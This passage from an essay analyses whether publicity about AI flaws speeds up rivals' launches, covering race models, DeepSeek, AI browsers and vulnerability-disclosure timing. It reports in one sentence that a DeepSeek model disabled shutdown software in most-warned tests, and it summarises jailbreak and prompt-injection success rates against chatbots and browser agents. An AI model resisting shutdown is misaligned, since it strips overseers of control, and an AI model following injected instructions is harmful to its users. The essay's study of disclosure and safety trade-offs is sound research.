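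Their historical example of the dangerous case is Sputnik. When the Soviet Union launched the satellite in October 1957, the United States, which had underestimated Soviet progress, learned that it was slightly behind. President Eisenhower then prioritized a delayed American satellite project. A test failed in December, but the country launched its first satellite in January 1958.

### What changes if the news is about a flaw

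Both models concern news about capabilities, but they can be extended to flaws. Suppose researchers reveal a flaw that all teams share, and everyone's chance of avoiding a disaster falls by a fifth. A team's payoff from winning and its payoff from a rival's success both shrink by a fifth, so it has no new reason to prefer one over the other and chooses the same safety level as before. In the example with a gap of 0.3, the chance of disaster rises from 70% to 76%, but no team slows down. The model by Emery-Xu and colleagues gives the same result because its payoffs have the same form.

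If only the leader has the flaw, the news can make the race more dangerous. With the same gap of 0.3 but e = 0.5, each team gets half the benefit of a rival's success, and a leader without the flaw can choose a safety level of 0.6. The second team could overtake by choosing just under 0.3, but its expected payoff would be about 0.3, the same as if it let the leader win (half of 0.6). Once the second team learns that the leader's chance of success is a fifth lower, letting the leader win is worth only 0.24, and overtaking becomes attractive. To stay ahead, the leader has to cut its safety level to 0.5. Its overall chance of success falls from 60% to 40%, 12 points because of the flaw itself and 8 because of the faster race.

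These results assume that no team can drop out or wait and that a disaster hurts everyone equally. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which the risk falls on the developer that cuts corners. In that model, news of a flaw can slow the race. Suppose a company earns an extra $10 million by skipping tests but would lose $100 million if its product failed. Skipping the tests is profitable on average only if the chance of failure is below 10%, so a published flaw that raises the company's estimate from 5% to 15% should lead it to test. A robotaxi company losing its permits after a crash fits this model quite well. A jailbreak that helps a stranger commit a crime fits the model by Armstrong and colleagues better, because the developer bears only a small part of the harm.

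News of a flaw may also change what competitors believe about the race. If they conclude that the leader is less capable than they thought, the gap looks smaller and the second team has more reason to hurry. If they conclude that nobody knows how to make the technology work reliably, they will lower their estimate of m and expect to gain less by cutting corners.

Unlike the teams in these models, many AI companies can sell flawed products at the same time. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider a similar case, a race in which the loser's precautions also affect the risk of disaster. Each side then takes fewer precautions, because it bears the full burden of being careful while its rival gets part of the benefit. In the version where neither side knows its own or its rival's capability, with enmity at 0.9 and both sides' precautions counting equally, they choose a safety level up to 45% lower.

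*Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that if competitors are only moderately hostile, the one that is behind doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the usual argument for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but objects that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind or after their opponent had chosen it. This gives some support to the idea that companies copy each other's risky launches, but the patterns come from exploratory analyses of people playing a game.

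### Galactica and ChatGPT

Meta released a public demo of Galactica, a language model for scientists, in November 2022 and took it down three days later, on November 17, because of an outcry over the model's invented facts. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30. ChatGPT also made up facts, yet it reached an estimated 100 million monthly users in two months (VentureBeat, 2023).

The timing could suggest that OpenAI rushed to take advantage of Meta's failure. *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!* (Tony, 2023) reproduces a New York Times column in which Kevin Roose writes that OpenAI's executives gave staff two weeks to release a chatbot, and that it came out 13 days later. The release was on November 30, so the instruction would date to November 17, the day Meta's Galactica went offline.

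However, Roose's sources gave another reason for the rush. OpenAI had planned to wait for its next model, GPT-4, but some executives feared that rivals would release chatbots first. Galactica's failure discouraged some employees, who doubted that ChatGPT would succeed after two of Meta's AI projects had done badly. Meta's projects may have convinced OpenAI's executives that a competitor was close, but the executives would then have been reacting to what Meta might launch next rather than to Galactica's mistakes. Competition that already existed explains the rush better than Galactica's failure does.

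The failure had a clearer effect on Meta. When it released its next language model, Llama, in February 2023, it required researchers to fill out a form to get access. LeCun said this was because of the abuse Meta had received over Galactica. Someone leaked the model online a week later, and in July Meta released Llama 2 for commercial use. Publicity about the flaw thus made Meta more careful for a few months, while its rival became the market leader with a product that had the same weakness.

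### Bing and Bard

Google announced its chatbot Bard on February 6, 2023, and Microsoft presented a chatbot for its Bing search engine the next day. Bard made a factual error in a demonstration, and Google lost $100 billion in market value, according to Fortune (2023). Fortune also reported a spike in downloads of the Bing app. People could move up the waiting list for Microsoft's chatbot by installing the app, which explains the spike at least as well as customers leaving Google over the mistake.

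Bing then failed more seriously, threatening some users and telling Roose that it loved him. On February 17, Microsoft limited conversations to five exchanges. Google opened Bard to the public on March 21. It had announced Bard before Bing's trouble began, and it had also declared a "code red" over ChatGPT and started speeding up many of its AI products, so the release may not have been an attempt to exploit that trouble.

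*In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution!* excerpts a New York Times investigation based on internal documents and interviews with 15 current and former employees. Two Google employees who reviewed AI products tried to stop the Bard launch, and Microsoft staff raised similar concerns about a planned chatbot. According to the investigation, the surprising success of ChatGPT made both companies more willing to take risks. In March, the Microsoft executive Sam Schillace told colleagues that it would be a fatal mistake to "worry about things that can be fixed later". He thought the first company to introduce a product wins in the long run, even if its lead is only a few weeks.

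Schillace believed the race was what Emery-Xu and colleagues call highly decisive. He was probably wrong, since Google launched six weeks later and still became one of the leading chatbot makers. But companies act on what they believe at the time, and a rival's success was enough to convince people at Microsoft that a few weeks mattered.

This case is the best evidence that companies learn from each other that the market tolerates flaws. Before ChatGPT, Google had reason to expect a backlash against any chatbot that made things up. Afterward, it could see that tens of millions of people would use one anyway. The new information was ChatGPT's popularity. Most AI researchers had already known for years that language models invent facts, and that knowledge alone had led Google to hold back.

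Later embarrassments slowed the companies responsible. Axios' *Big tech companies trip in race to take AI mainstream* (2024) reported that Google had reduced the number of AI summaries in its search results after criticism, around the time Microsoft postponed Recall. It attributed both problems to known flaws and warned that such products would make the public less willing to trust AI. It did not report that a rival had launched anything sooner because of these problems.

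### DeepSeek

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on January 20, 2025. Within two weeks, researchers reported that all of their jailbreak attempts against it had worked (Dyos, 2025). NIST (2025) later tried a common jailbreak on a newer version of R1, DeepSeek's most secure model at the time. The model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

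DeepSeek spread quickly anyway. NIST reported that downloads of its models had grown by nearly 1,000% since January. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* adds that DeepSeek's V3.1 model received 97.5 million queries in four weeks on OpenRouter, a platform for accessing many companies' models. That was about 25% more than the American open-weight model used for comparison received in its first month.

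Price and ability explain this growth better than the safeguard failures do. CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek* attributes the early excitement to signs that a Chinese company had nearly caught up with American ones at lower cost. CAISI (2026) found that a newer model, V4 Pro, was about eight months behind the leading American models but cheaper to run than a comparable American one on five of seven tests. Some users may have liked the weak safeguards because the model refused fewer requests, but these sources do not measure how many did. But Italy, Taiwan, Australia and South Korea were among the governments that blocked DeepSeek's app or banned it from official devices, according to CSIS.

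R1 also provides direct evidence that publicity about a capability speeds up a rival. On January 27, 2025, Altman praised what the model could do for its price and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". The jailbreak results came out several days later, so they could not have influenced him.

DeepSeek's slow repairs are consistent with the company having learned that weak safeguards drive away few customers. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, found that V4 Pro refused every harmful request made directly, but that a jailbreak published for an earlier DeepSeek model still worked on it unchanged. DeepSeek had either not tried to fix the problem or tried and failed.

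Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) found the August version of V4 Pro substantially safer than the April one. Attackers who adapted their methods could still reduce the August version's safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, though additional safeguards around the model recovered 18 to 47 of those points. DeepSeek paid for the assessment but could not veto the findings. The improvement followed the publication by Struppek and colleagues in May, but it could also have come from work already under way.

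Users adopted DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash without waiting for proof that it was safe. It was the most-used model on OpenRouter in the week after its release on October 17, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). The Chinese safety group Fangcun AI found it safer than earlier DeepSeek models. However, when warned that shutdown was imminent, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests, and in 2% when told to allow the shutdown. Reuters reported these results on October 27, after that first week, so early users were not ignoring them.

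Other Chinese developers have released models with weak safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, from DeepSeek's competitor Z.ai, refused none of the hazardous cybersecurity and biology tasks in one evaluation. Safety work costs money, so Z.ai had a reason to do little of it regardless of DeepSeek's success, though it may also have concluded from that success that customers don't mind weak safeguards.

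Customers also have little information for choosing a safer model. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) describes a study of 857 releases by nine leading Chinese companies. Only 31 had a published safety result for that specific model, and only 9 had one by launch.

### AI browsers

An AI browser includes an agent that can read web pages, click and type for the user, which exposes the user to prompt injection. Perplexity launched its AI browser, Comet, in July 2025. In August, Brave, which makes a competing browser, published a prompt injection that could make Comet reveal a user's private data. OpenAI launched an AI browser, ChatGPT Atlas, on October 21. The next day its head of security, Dane Stuckey, acknowledged that prompt injection was still unsolved.

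OpenAI was working on its browser before Brave published the flaw in Comet. News reports in early July said the browser would come out within weeks, so OpenAI did not launch early to exploit Comet's trouble. If those reports were right, OpenAI launched about three months later than planned, perhaps partly for security reasons. It had other reasons to want a browser, such as depending less on Google, whose Chrome most people use.

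Two other companies moved more cautiously. In August 2025 Anthropic limited its new browser agent to 1,000 customers and published tests in which prompt injections succeeded 23.6% of the time without its new defences and 11.2% with them. It opened the agent to all paying customers by the end of the year. Brave was developing a similar feature when it published the flaw in Comet. It did not release an early test version until December, and it kept the feature off by default and separate from the user's normal browsing.

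These companies all knew about the same weakness but moved at different speeds, so knowing about it did not determine when they launched. Brave is the most informative case because it could have immediately used Comet's failure to promote its own agent. Instead, it seems to have treated the flaw as a reason to design its product differently, although a small company might have needed the months before launch anyway.

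### The Pentagon's AI strategy

The Pentagon said in its January 2026 AI strategy that moving too slowly is riskier than using imperfectly aligned AI, meaning AI that doesn't fully do what its users intend. It set a goal of making new models available to the department within 30 days of public release. DARPA's SABER tests still had about a year to run then. The two plans don't directly conflict, because the tests have started with vehicles and drones, but under its strategy the Pentagon won't wait for researchers to measure the risk before it adopts new models.

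Publicity about flaws may have influenced the strategy's wording, since officials would have little need to defend imperfect alignment if nobody had heard of it. But publicity does not explain the haste. The strategy's main argument is that the United States must stay ahead of its military rivals, and officials could have made that argument even if no jailbreaks had been published.

The race model suggests why more demonstrations might not change such a policy. In the extended version of the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a military that considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster (an enmity of 1) chooses the same safety level whether it learns of a flaw in its own system, its rival's, or both. Real officials have other options, such as keeping a weapon out of service until it passes a test, so demonstrations could still affect what they do with a particular system.

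### How much evidence there is of acceleration

There is very little evidence that publicity about a flaw has itself made a rival launch sooner. No document or statement from any of these cases shows a company launching earlier because a competitor's product had failed. The strongest hint is that Galactica and ChatGPT came out close together, but the people who described OpenAI's decision gave a different reason for it.

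There is much better evidence that publicity about capabilities makes rivals speed up. Internal documents and employees' accounts connect the haste at Google and Microsoft to ChatGPT's success, and Altman said publicly that OpenAI would bring releases forward because of R1.

This difference may partly reflect what companies are willing to say. An executive can publicly praise a competitor's impressive model, but would look bad announcing an early launch to profit from a competitor's accident. The effect may also be too small to notice. If a flaw in a rival's product made a company launch two weeks earlier, outsiders would need to know the original date to detect the change, and companies rarely publish internal schedules. Researchers could use leaked plans or documents from lawsuits to compare planned and actual launch dates before and after a competitor's failure.

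Acceleration is most plausible when a demonstration reveals both a flaw and a valuable ability. For example, rivals who read that a jailbroken model wrote working code for a cyberattack learn that such a model is possible and roughly how good it is. They would find nothing they want to copy in a report that stickers can fool an image classifier.

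## How fixing a flaw can increase deployment

A demonstration can also help the company whose product failed deploy it faster. If the flaw was keeping people from using the product, fixing the flaw removes that obstacle. In a 2024 remark quoted by the University of Edinburgh, Nicholas Carlini said that developers won't be able to deploy machine learning models as widely as they would like "if it's trivial to make them do bad things".

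Fixing a flaw increases deployment only if the flaw was holding the product back. Companies used image classifiers in the real world without fixing adversarial examples, although many researchers once thought, according to Nature (2024), that developers would have to fix them first. A fix would therefore have done little to change the companies' plans.

### A simple model

Suppose a company gives a task to an AI system whenever the benefit is greater than the expected loss:

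benefit > p × L

Here p is the probability that the system fails at the task, and L is the loss from a failure. Some tasks are worth more than others, so a lower p makes more of them worth automating. If q(p) is the number of tasks the company automates, then

expected harm = p × q(p) × L

Halving p therefore increases total harm if the company responds by more than doubling the number of tasks.

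Suppose a failure costs $1,000, and the company has 100 tasks worth $30 each and 200 tasks worth $15 each. At a failure probability of 2%, the expected loss is $20 per task, so the company automates only the $30 tasks. If a repair reduces the probability to 1%, the expected loss falls to $10 and the $15 tasks become worthwhile too.

| Failure probability | Tasks automated | Expected failures | Value of tasks | Expected harm | Net gain |
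|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100 | 2 | $3,000 | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| 1% | 300 | 3 | $6,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| 0.5% | 300 | 1.5 | $6,000 | $1,500 | $4,500 |

Cutting the failure rate from 2% to 1% raises the expected harm by half. If the company had only 50 of the $15 tasks, harm would fall, because 150 tasks at 1% produce 1.5 failures, compared with 2 before the repair. Harm also eventually falls if the developer keeps improving the system, because the company runs out of tasks to add. A repair is most dangerous when it makes the system just good enough for the company to add many new tasks.

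The company gains from the repair even though failures increase, but other people may lose. Cutting the failure rate from 2% to 1% earns the company an extra $2,000 and causes one more failure. If each failure also costs outsiders more than $2,000, the repair does more harm than good. This is more likely with jailbreaks than with prompt injections, since jailbreaks mostly harm outsiders.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) applies similar reasoning to AI agents that might seek power in unintended ways. It argues that people may adjust their use of AI to how safe it is, so agents too unreliable to be useful are less worrying than those that behave well enough to seem worth deploying.

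### Risk compensation in cars

The best-known evidence on risk compensation comes from car safety. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that seat belts encourage reckless driving by making crashes less dangerous for the driver. In Chicago Booth's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he recalls comparing the actual death rate with an estimate of the rate without belts, and finding no benefit. Peltzman concluded that more deaths among people outside the cars had offset the benefit to those inside (Robertson, 1977, *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*).

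Later studies don't support a full offset. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found that drivers offset some of the benefit, but the direct effect of the safety devices was much larger. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) used data on seat belt use from every US jurisdiction. It found that wearing belts reduced total deaths, though by significantly less than the government had estimated, and found no significant evidence of more dangerous driving. According to Chicago Booth, Peltzman now calls his original study "a primitive piece of work", but says that critics accept the basic theory and disagree about the size of the effect.

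People can also take more risks without suffering more harm. A 2010 study of NASCAR races, cited by Econlib, found that compulsory head-and-neck restraints led to more accidents per race but almost eliminated serious injuries to drivers, so counting only accidents would have made the restraints look like a failure.

The offset could be larger for AI than for cars. A driver who feels safer may go faster, but is unlikely to drive ten times as far. A company that trusts its AI agent more can give it ten times as many tasks within a year, and can also stop checking its work. Drivers also risk their own lives, whereas much of the harm from a company's AI may fall on people outside the company. So although the car studies show that a full offset is not inevitable, they are a poor guide to how large the offset will be for AI.

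### Rival states and safer weapons

Competition can strengthen risk compensation. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model two states racing for a technology that could cause a disaster for both. In each period, a state can wait and learn more, use the most powerful version it can build, or, if it has enough knowledge, use a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win the race but also to cause a disaster. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can use the technology without risk.

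In one of their examples, one state starts ahead, and each considers losing the race 30% as bad as a disaster. If using the most powerful version carries a risk of disaster above about 20%, both states can hold back from using it. Below about 17%, both always use it. With the paper's other settings, and assuming the states behave as cautiously as the model allows, the overall chance of disaster can be calculated as follows:

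| Risk each time a state uses its most powerful version | What the states do | Overall chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | Wait, and use a weaker version if the second state catches up | about 4% |
| 15% | Always use the most powerful version | about 16% |
| 5% | Always use the most powerful version | about 5% |

Reducing the risk from 25% to 15% makes a disaster four times as likely. Further reductions then make a disaster less likely, because the states are already using the powerful version and can't respond by using it more. But even at 5%, a disaster is slightly more likely than it was at the start.

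Greater hostility between states makes a disaster more likely, but it also makes safety improvements more likely to help. Bitter enemies may use the most powerful version of a technology even when it is very dangerous, so making it safer does less to change their behaviour. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes do more good by making a weaker version safer, so that states choose it over the powerful one.

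The sudden jump in risk depends on each state having only a few options. A company can add customers or tasks gradually, so its total risk is likely to change more smoothly. The model also assumes that each state knows how advanced the other is. It shows that better safety can increase total risk in a race, but it doesn't estimate how often this happens.

### Whether alignment research speeds up AI

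AI safety researchers have a similar dispute about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In this method, people rate a model's answers, and developers train the model to give answers that people would rate highly. This makes a chatbot better at doing what its users want, and therefore easier to sell.

Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, has defended the research. He argues that researchers need to try basic methods before they can study harder alignment problems, and that companies would have developed RLHF anyway once it became profitable. He also argues that keeping AI bad at following instructions might hide how capable it is, making progress more abrupt when people found out. He guesses that the research brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

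Critics think the effect was much larger. One argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and the earlier GPT-3, and that ChatGPT's success sped up AI as much as roughly $10 billion of extra investment. Christiano replied that the underlying model had also improved, that the free chat interface mattered more, and that training on examples of good conversations would have worked about as well. He estimated that ChatGPT's release brought advanced AI forward by 1 to 4 weeks, while the critic thought 8 to 16.

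The critic also pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, whose threats to users suggested that a chatbot trained without RLHF would be hard to sell. This would support the critic's view if Bing had been trained without RLHF, but outsiders were only guessing at how Microsoft had trained it, and Microsoft may simply have trained it badly. Even if RLHF was essential to ChatGPT, companies had such a strong commercial reason to develop RLHF that they would probably have done so before long.

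*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) proposes that safety researchers report how much their work improves a model's general abilities as well as its safety, and try to avoid improving general abilities. This would help identify cases like RLHF, but it would miss some security fixes. A filter that blocks prompt injections doesn't make an agent more intelligent, but a company may connect the agent to a million email accounts because of it.

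In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) ask whether safety measures could make an eventual catastrophe worse. They compare AI to a rock climber who is certain to fall. Chalk would help her get higher first, making the fall more dangerous. Similarly, if AI is certain to fail at some point, a safety measure that postpones the first failure means the AI will be more powerful when it happens. By failure they mean an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.

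The argument is much weaker if failure isn't certain. Suppose a later failure would be ten times as bad as an early one. A safety measure that only postpones the failure does harm, but one that also reduces its probability from 100% to 5% halves the expected damage. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can improve that much, because people and institutions are fallible and near-perfect control is hard to achieve. They also consider the reply that AI's benefits outweigh the damage. They acknowledge that most people think air travel is worth it, even though aircraft checklists may have led to larger planes and deadlier crashes.

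### The release of Anthropic's browser agent

Anthropic's browser agent is the best-documented case of a company expanding a product as it repaired a known flaw. When the pilot began in August 2025, prompt injections succeeded 11.2% of the time despite the agent's defences. Anthropic said in *Piloting Claude for Chrome* that it would expand access as its safety measures improved, and that it first wanted to get such rates "much closer to zero". Willison (2025) called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that it was a good idea to release such agents without complete protection.

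In November 2025 Anthropic tested the agent against a program that tried many known attack techniques and adapted them. The attacks succeeded 10.7% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4 with the old safeguards, 2.0% with improved safeguards, and 1.4% against the newer Claude Opus 4.5 with the improved safeguards. Anthropic opened the agent to everyone on its Max plan and said these improvements had "informed our decision to expand".

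In 2026, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* announced that the agent was leaving its test phase on every paid plan. The agent could now act without the user approving each step, because a safety classifier checks each action instead. Anthropic credited its defences for the wider release, so the repair increased both the number of users and how much the agent could do unsupervised.

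Anthropic's explanation is credible because it announced in August, before it knew the later results, that wider access would depend on better safety. But it also had commercial reasons to expand, since OpenAI had launched a competing browser in October. The case shows more about repairs than about publicity, because Anthropic found many of the weaknesses in its own tests and might have fixed them without an outside demonstration.

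We can't tell whether the expansion led to more harm. The attack success rate fell from 10.7% to 1.4%, a factor of about 7.6. If attackers had targeted each user equally often, successful attacks would have increased once the agent had more than about 7,600 users. The Max plan probably had more subscribers than that, but not all of them would have used the agent. Attackers may also have ignored the agent while it was new, and they may target it more as it spreads.

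Later testing suggests that the November figure was too optimistic. In Anthropic's newer test, which uses stronger attacks from professional testers, attacks succeeded 16.7% of the time against Opus 4.5 with the strongest safeguards available in November 2025. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Anthropic also changed the model's settings and how it judged success. But as with KataGo, the fix seems to have worked less well against new attacks.

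A company that overestimates a repair can end up worse off than before. In the earlier example, suppose the company believes the failure probability has fallen to 1% when it is still 2%. It automates all 300 tasks, expecting three failures, and gets six. Those failures cost $6,000, which is the entire value of the tasks, so the company gains nothing. Without the supposed repair, it would have gained $1,000.

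The latest defences did much better on the stronger test. Anthropic reports that no attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5 or Mythos 5, and that 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5, all in low-severity scenarios. Attackers may again find methods this test doesn't cover, but the defences now stop the kind of attack the November safeguards mostly missed.

OpenAI released an agent with less evidence that it had dealt with the problem. The Decoder (2025), citing The Information, reported that concerns about prompt injection had apparently delayed Operator, an agent that uses a browser on the customer's behalf. OpenAI launched it on January 23, 2025. Willison quotes OpenAI's warning that resistance to attack was "still an open research problem", although the company had added several layers of protection. These protections may have made the risk acceptable to OpenAI, or the company may have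 decided it had waited long enough.

Customers may judge the risk differently from the developer. In December 2025, when OpenAI's browser was already in use, the security researcher Charlie Eriksen told Fortune (2025) that it was reasonable to doubt whether the trade-off made sense for everyday users. Anthropic's Fable 5 returned after the company added a new classifier. Its case differs from those of both agents because the government had to accept the fix.

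### When wider use is a gain

A repair does not always lead to wider use, because it can make the product less useful. During the pilot, Anthropic blocked its browser agent from financial websites, and the agent asked for confirmation before making purchases or sharing personal data. Suppose that in the earlier example, the repair reduces the failure probability from 2% to 1% but adds confirmations that cost $8 of a worker's time per task. The $15 tasks are then worth $7, less than the expected loss of $10, so the company doesn't automate them. It still automates only the original 100 tasks, and expected failures fall from two to one.

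The inconvenience of confirmations may be temporary. Anthropic's newer classifier replaced many of them, making the agent more convenient and harder to attack. Fixes that do both are the most likely to increase deployment.

Wider use can also reduce total harm even if the AI system fails more often, because people make mistakes on the tasks a company doesn't give to AI. Suppose employees fail at 3% of the 200 cheaper tasks, and each of their failures does as much harm as an AI failure. Before the repair, we would expect two AI failures and six human ones. Afterwards, the AI does all 300 tasks and we would expect it to fail three times. Total failures fall from eight to three, but a database of AI incidents would show only that AI failures rose from two to three.

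The people who decide whether to use AI may give this comparison too little weight. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) describes how a mistake that a human would not have made can outweigh a system's overall benefits. Officials may be blamed for such a mistake but get little credit for the accidents the system prevented, so they may use AI less than would be best for the public. The paper's example is the withdrawal of Cruise's robotaxis, but Cruise's failure to tell regulators that a car had dragged a pedestrian probably mattered more than any such bias.

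Some researchers see wider use as one of the purposes of safety work. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) defines the field as research that makes the adoption of machine learning more beneficial. The researchers argue that ready-made safety methods would make safe systems cheaper to build and reduce the pressure to take shortcuts, while severe accidents could stop people from enjoying the technology's benefits. On this view, a repair that brings in more users is a success if the system is safe enough for their uses.

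For some products, however, the harm comes from the system working as intended. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) points out that reducing bias in a model can improve surveillance. Microsoft, IBM and Megvii made their systems fairer to darker-skinned women by correcting errors in how the systems classified them. But if the police use a similarly improved system to track peaceful protesters, its greater accuracy makes it more harmful, and the number of failures doesn't measure that harm.

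## What safety researchers should disclose, to whom and when

A researcher who finds a flaw in an AI system has six main options: publish everything, announce the flaw but keep the method private, tell the developer first and publish later, tell a government, tell other developers whose systems may have the same flaw, or stay silent. Researchers can combine most of these. Someone who finds a universal jailbreak might send it to the developer today, warn two other companies next week, and publish a description without the working prompts after three months. The order matters because researchers can't retract what they have already revealed.

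AI researchers argued about partial publication in 2019, when OpenAI held back the larger versions of its language model GPT-2 because people might use them to mass-produce fake news and product reviews. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe describe the dispute in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. OpenAI called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Two master's students at Brown University then built and published their own version to show that an attacker could easily do the same. The students' argument is sound for attackers as capable as they were, but holding the model back could still have hindered the many attackers who are less capable.

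### When publication helps defenders more than attackers

Shevlane and Dafoe first ask whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or hearing it from each other, and whether they could understand and use it. Publication helps attackers most when they are skilled enough to apply a finding but not to make it themselves, which the paper calls a "Goldilocks zone". A working prompt extends this zone to people with almost no skill, while a general description of the technique mainly helps experts who had nearly found it already.

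The same two questions apply to defenders, but how much defenders gain also depends on how many more people will work on a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it is to get it to everyone who needs it.

Ordinary software does well on the last two questions, since a patch usually removes the flaw completely and often installs automatically. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key and lock, and the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system in each building. Some AI misuse is even harder to defend against because it exploits social habits. Criminals have used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone, and nobody can patch people's habit of recognizing each other by voice. For these reasons, Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research reduces security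 in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

They mostly considered AI as a tool for attacking something else. When the flaw is in the AI system itself, the right disclosure depends on the product. A developer can at least partly fix a hosted chatbot, but can't fix copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Publishing a jailbreak of an open-weight model therefore mainly helps attackers and the developers of later models. A prompt injection vulnerability may also have no complete fix, but users who hear of it can disconnect the agent from their email.

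Because machine learning systems are hard to patch, CSET recommends that researchers spend less effort on persuading vendors to release patches and more on telling users how to limit the damage. It also recommends that disclosures include working attacks, partly because customers often adapt a model to their own needs and can't otherwise tell whether their version is vulnerable. CSET considered working attacks fairly safe to share because they were fragile and often failed outside the laboratory. That advice is reasonable for a sticker that stops fooling a camera when the light changes, but bad for a jailbreak that anyone can copy into a chatbot.

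Researchers often justify publishing by saying that someone else soon will. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this excuse and ask researchers to consider "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" If ten groups find the same dangerous method and each publishes because it assumes another will, the method becomes public even if all ten would have preferred secrecy. Researchers should still consider whether attackers are likely to find the method on their own, since secrecy achieves little if they are.

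### Whether disclosure leads to more attacks

The best data again come from ordinary software. In *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* (2006), Arora, Nandkumar and Telang counted attacks on decoy computers. On average, flaws that were public and patched attracted more attacks than flaws that were secret or still unpatched. When a vendor released a patch for a previously unknown flaw, attacks jumped and then declined. A likely reason is that attackers can use a patch to find the flaw, and many users take weeks to install it.

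In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitraş (2012) studied flaws that attackers exploited before anyone disclosed them. The attacks went on for an average of 312 days before disclosure, and afterwards their number grew by up to 100,000 times. Secrecy had failed to protect the first victims, but it had kept the number of attacks down. The study covers only 18 flaws, all of which attackers had already found, so it provides no evidence about flaws that attackers would never have discovered.

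Disclosure doesn't always have this effect. In Mosk's study of Project Glasswing, attackers did not exploit more flaws even though companies disclosed many more of them. But those companies had usually prepared a fix first.

A hosted chatbot should avoid most of the jump in attacks that follows a software patch, because its users have nothing to install. The remaining danger is that attackers could vary the published method or use it on other models. For example, a jailbreak published for one DeepSeek model later worked unchanged on a newer one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. These reports show demand, but we don't know whether the groups learned the methods from researchers, from social media or by trial and error. Developers could help answer this by counting attempts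 to use a jailbreak before and after its publication.

### How long to wait before publishing

If a researcher tells the developer first, someone still has to decide how long to keep the flaw secret. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models this choice. A public body sets a deadline after which it will publish the flaw, and the vendor then decides when to release a patch. The cost to society is the cost of patching plus all of users' losses, but the vendor pays only for the patch and a share λ of those losses, as in Telang and Wattal's formula. Because faster patches cost more to develop and λ is usually below 1, a vendor left alone takes longer than is best for society. A deadline hurries the vendor, but if it passes without a patch, every attacker can learn of the flaw while users are still exposed.

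Suppose a patch costs $36 million divided by the number of days the vendor takes to make it. Until the patch is released, users lose $10,000 a day if the flaw is secret, because a few attackers find it anyway, and $200,000 a day if it is public. The vendor bears a quarter of these losses. For simplicity, assume the patch protects everyone immediately.

| When the researcher publishes | Day of the patch | Cost of patching | Users' losses | Total |
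|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only after a patch | 120 | $0.3 million | $1.2 million | $1.5 million |
| On day 60 | 60 | $0.6 million | $0.6 million | $1.2 million |
| Immediately | 27 | $1.3 million | $5.4 million | $6.7 million |

The 60-day deadline works because missing it would cost the vendor $50,000 a day (a quarter of $200,000), while each day of delay at that point saves only about $10,000 in development costs. Immediate publication produces the fastest patch but costs the most, because it leaves users exposed for 27 days.

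The best deadline changes if the developer bears less of the harm, as with a jailbreak whose victims are mostly outsiders. If λ is only 1%, missing the 60-day deadline costs the developer $2,000 a day, so it releases the patch on day 134 instead, and the total cost rises to almost $16 million. In this example, the researcher would do better to allow about 134 days, which the developer would meet, at a total cost of $1.6 million. Giving a careless developer less time backfires if missing the deadline costs it little. A government could change this by making the developer liable for more of the harm.

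Independent discovery, by contrast, shortens the best deadline. In the original example, the deadline falls from 60 days to 30 if more attackers find the flaw themselves and losses while it is secret rise to $40,000 a day. AI is probably making independent discovery of software flaws more common. In 2026 Hyunwoo Kim privately reported a serious flaw in Linux, and Kuan-Ting Chen independently reported it nine hours later. The plan to keep it quiet for a few days failed when somebody else noticed the public repair and worked out what it was for. Melissa Hathaway argues that AI now finds software flaws so quickly that governments, vendors and the operators of critical infrastructure must coordinate disclosure and speed up repairs (abstract reproduced in Schneier, 2026, *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI*).

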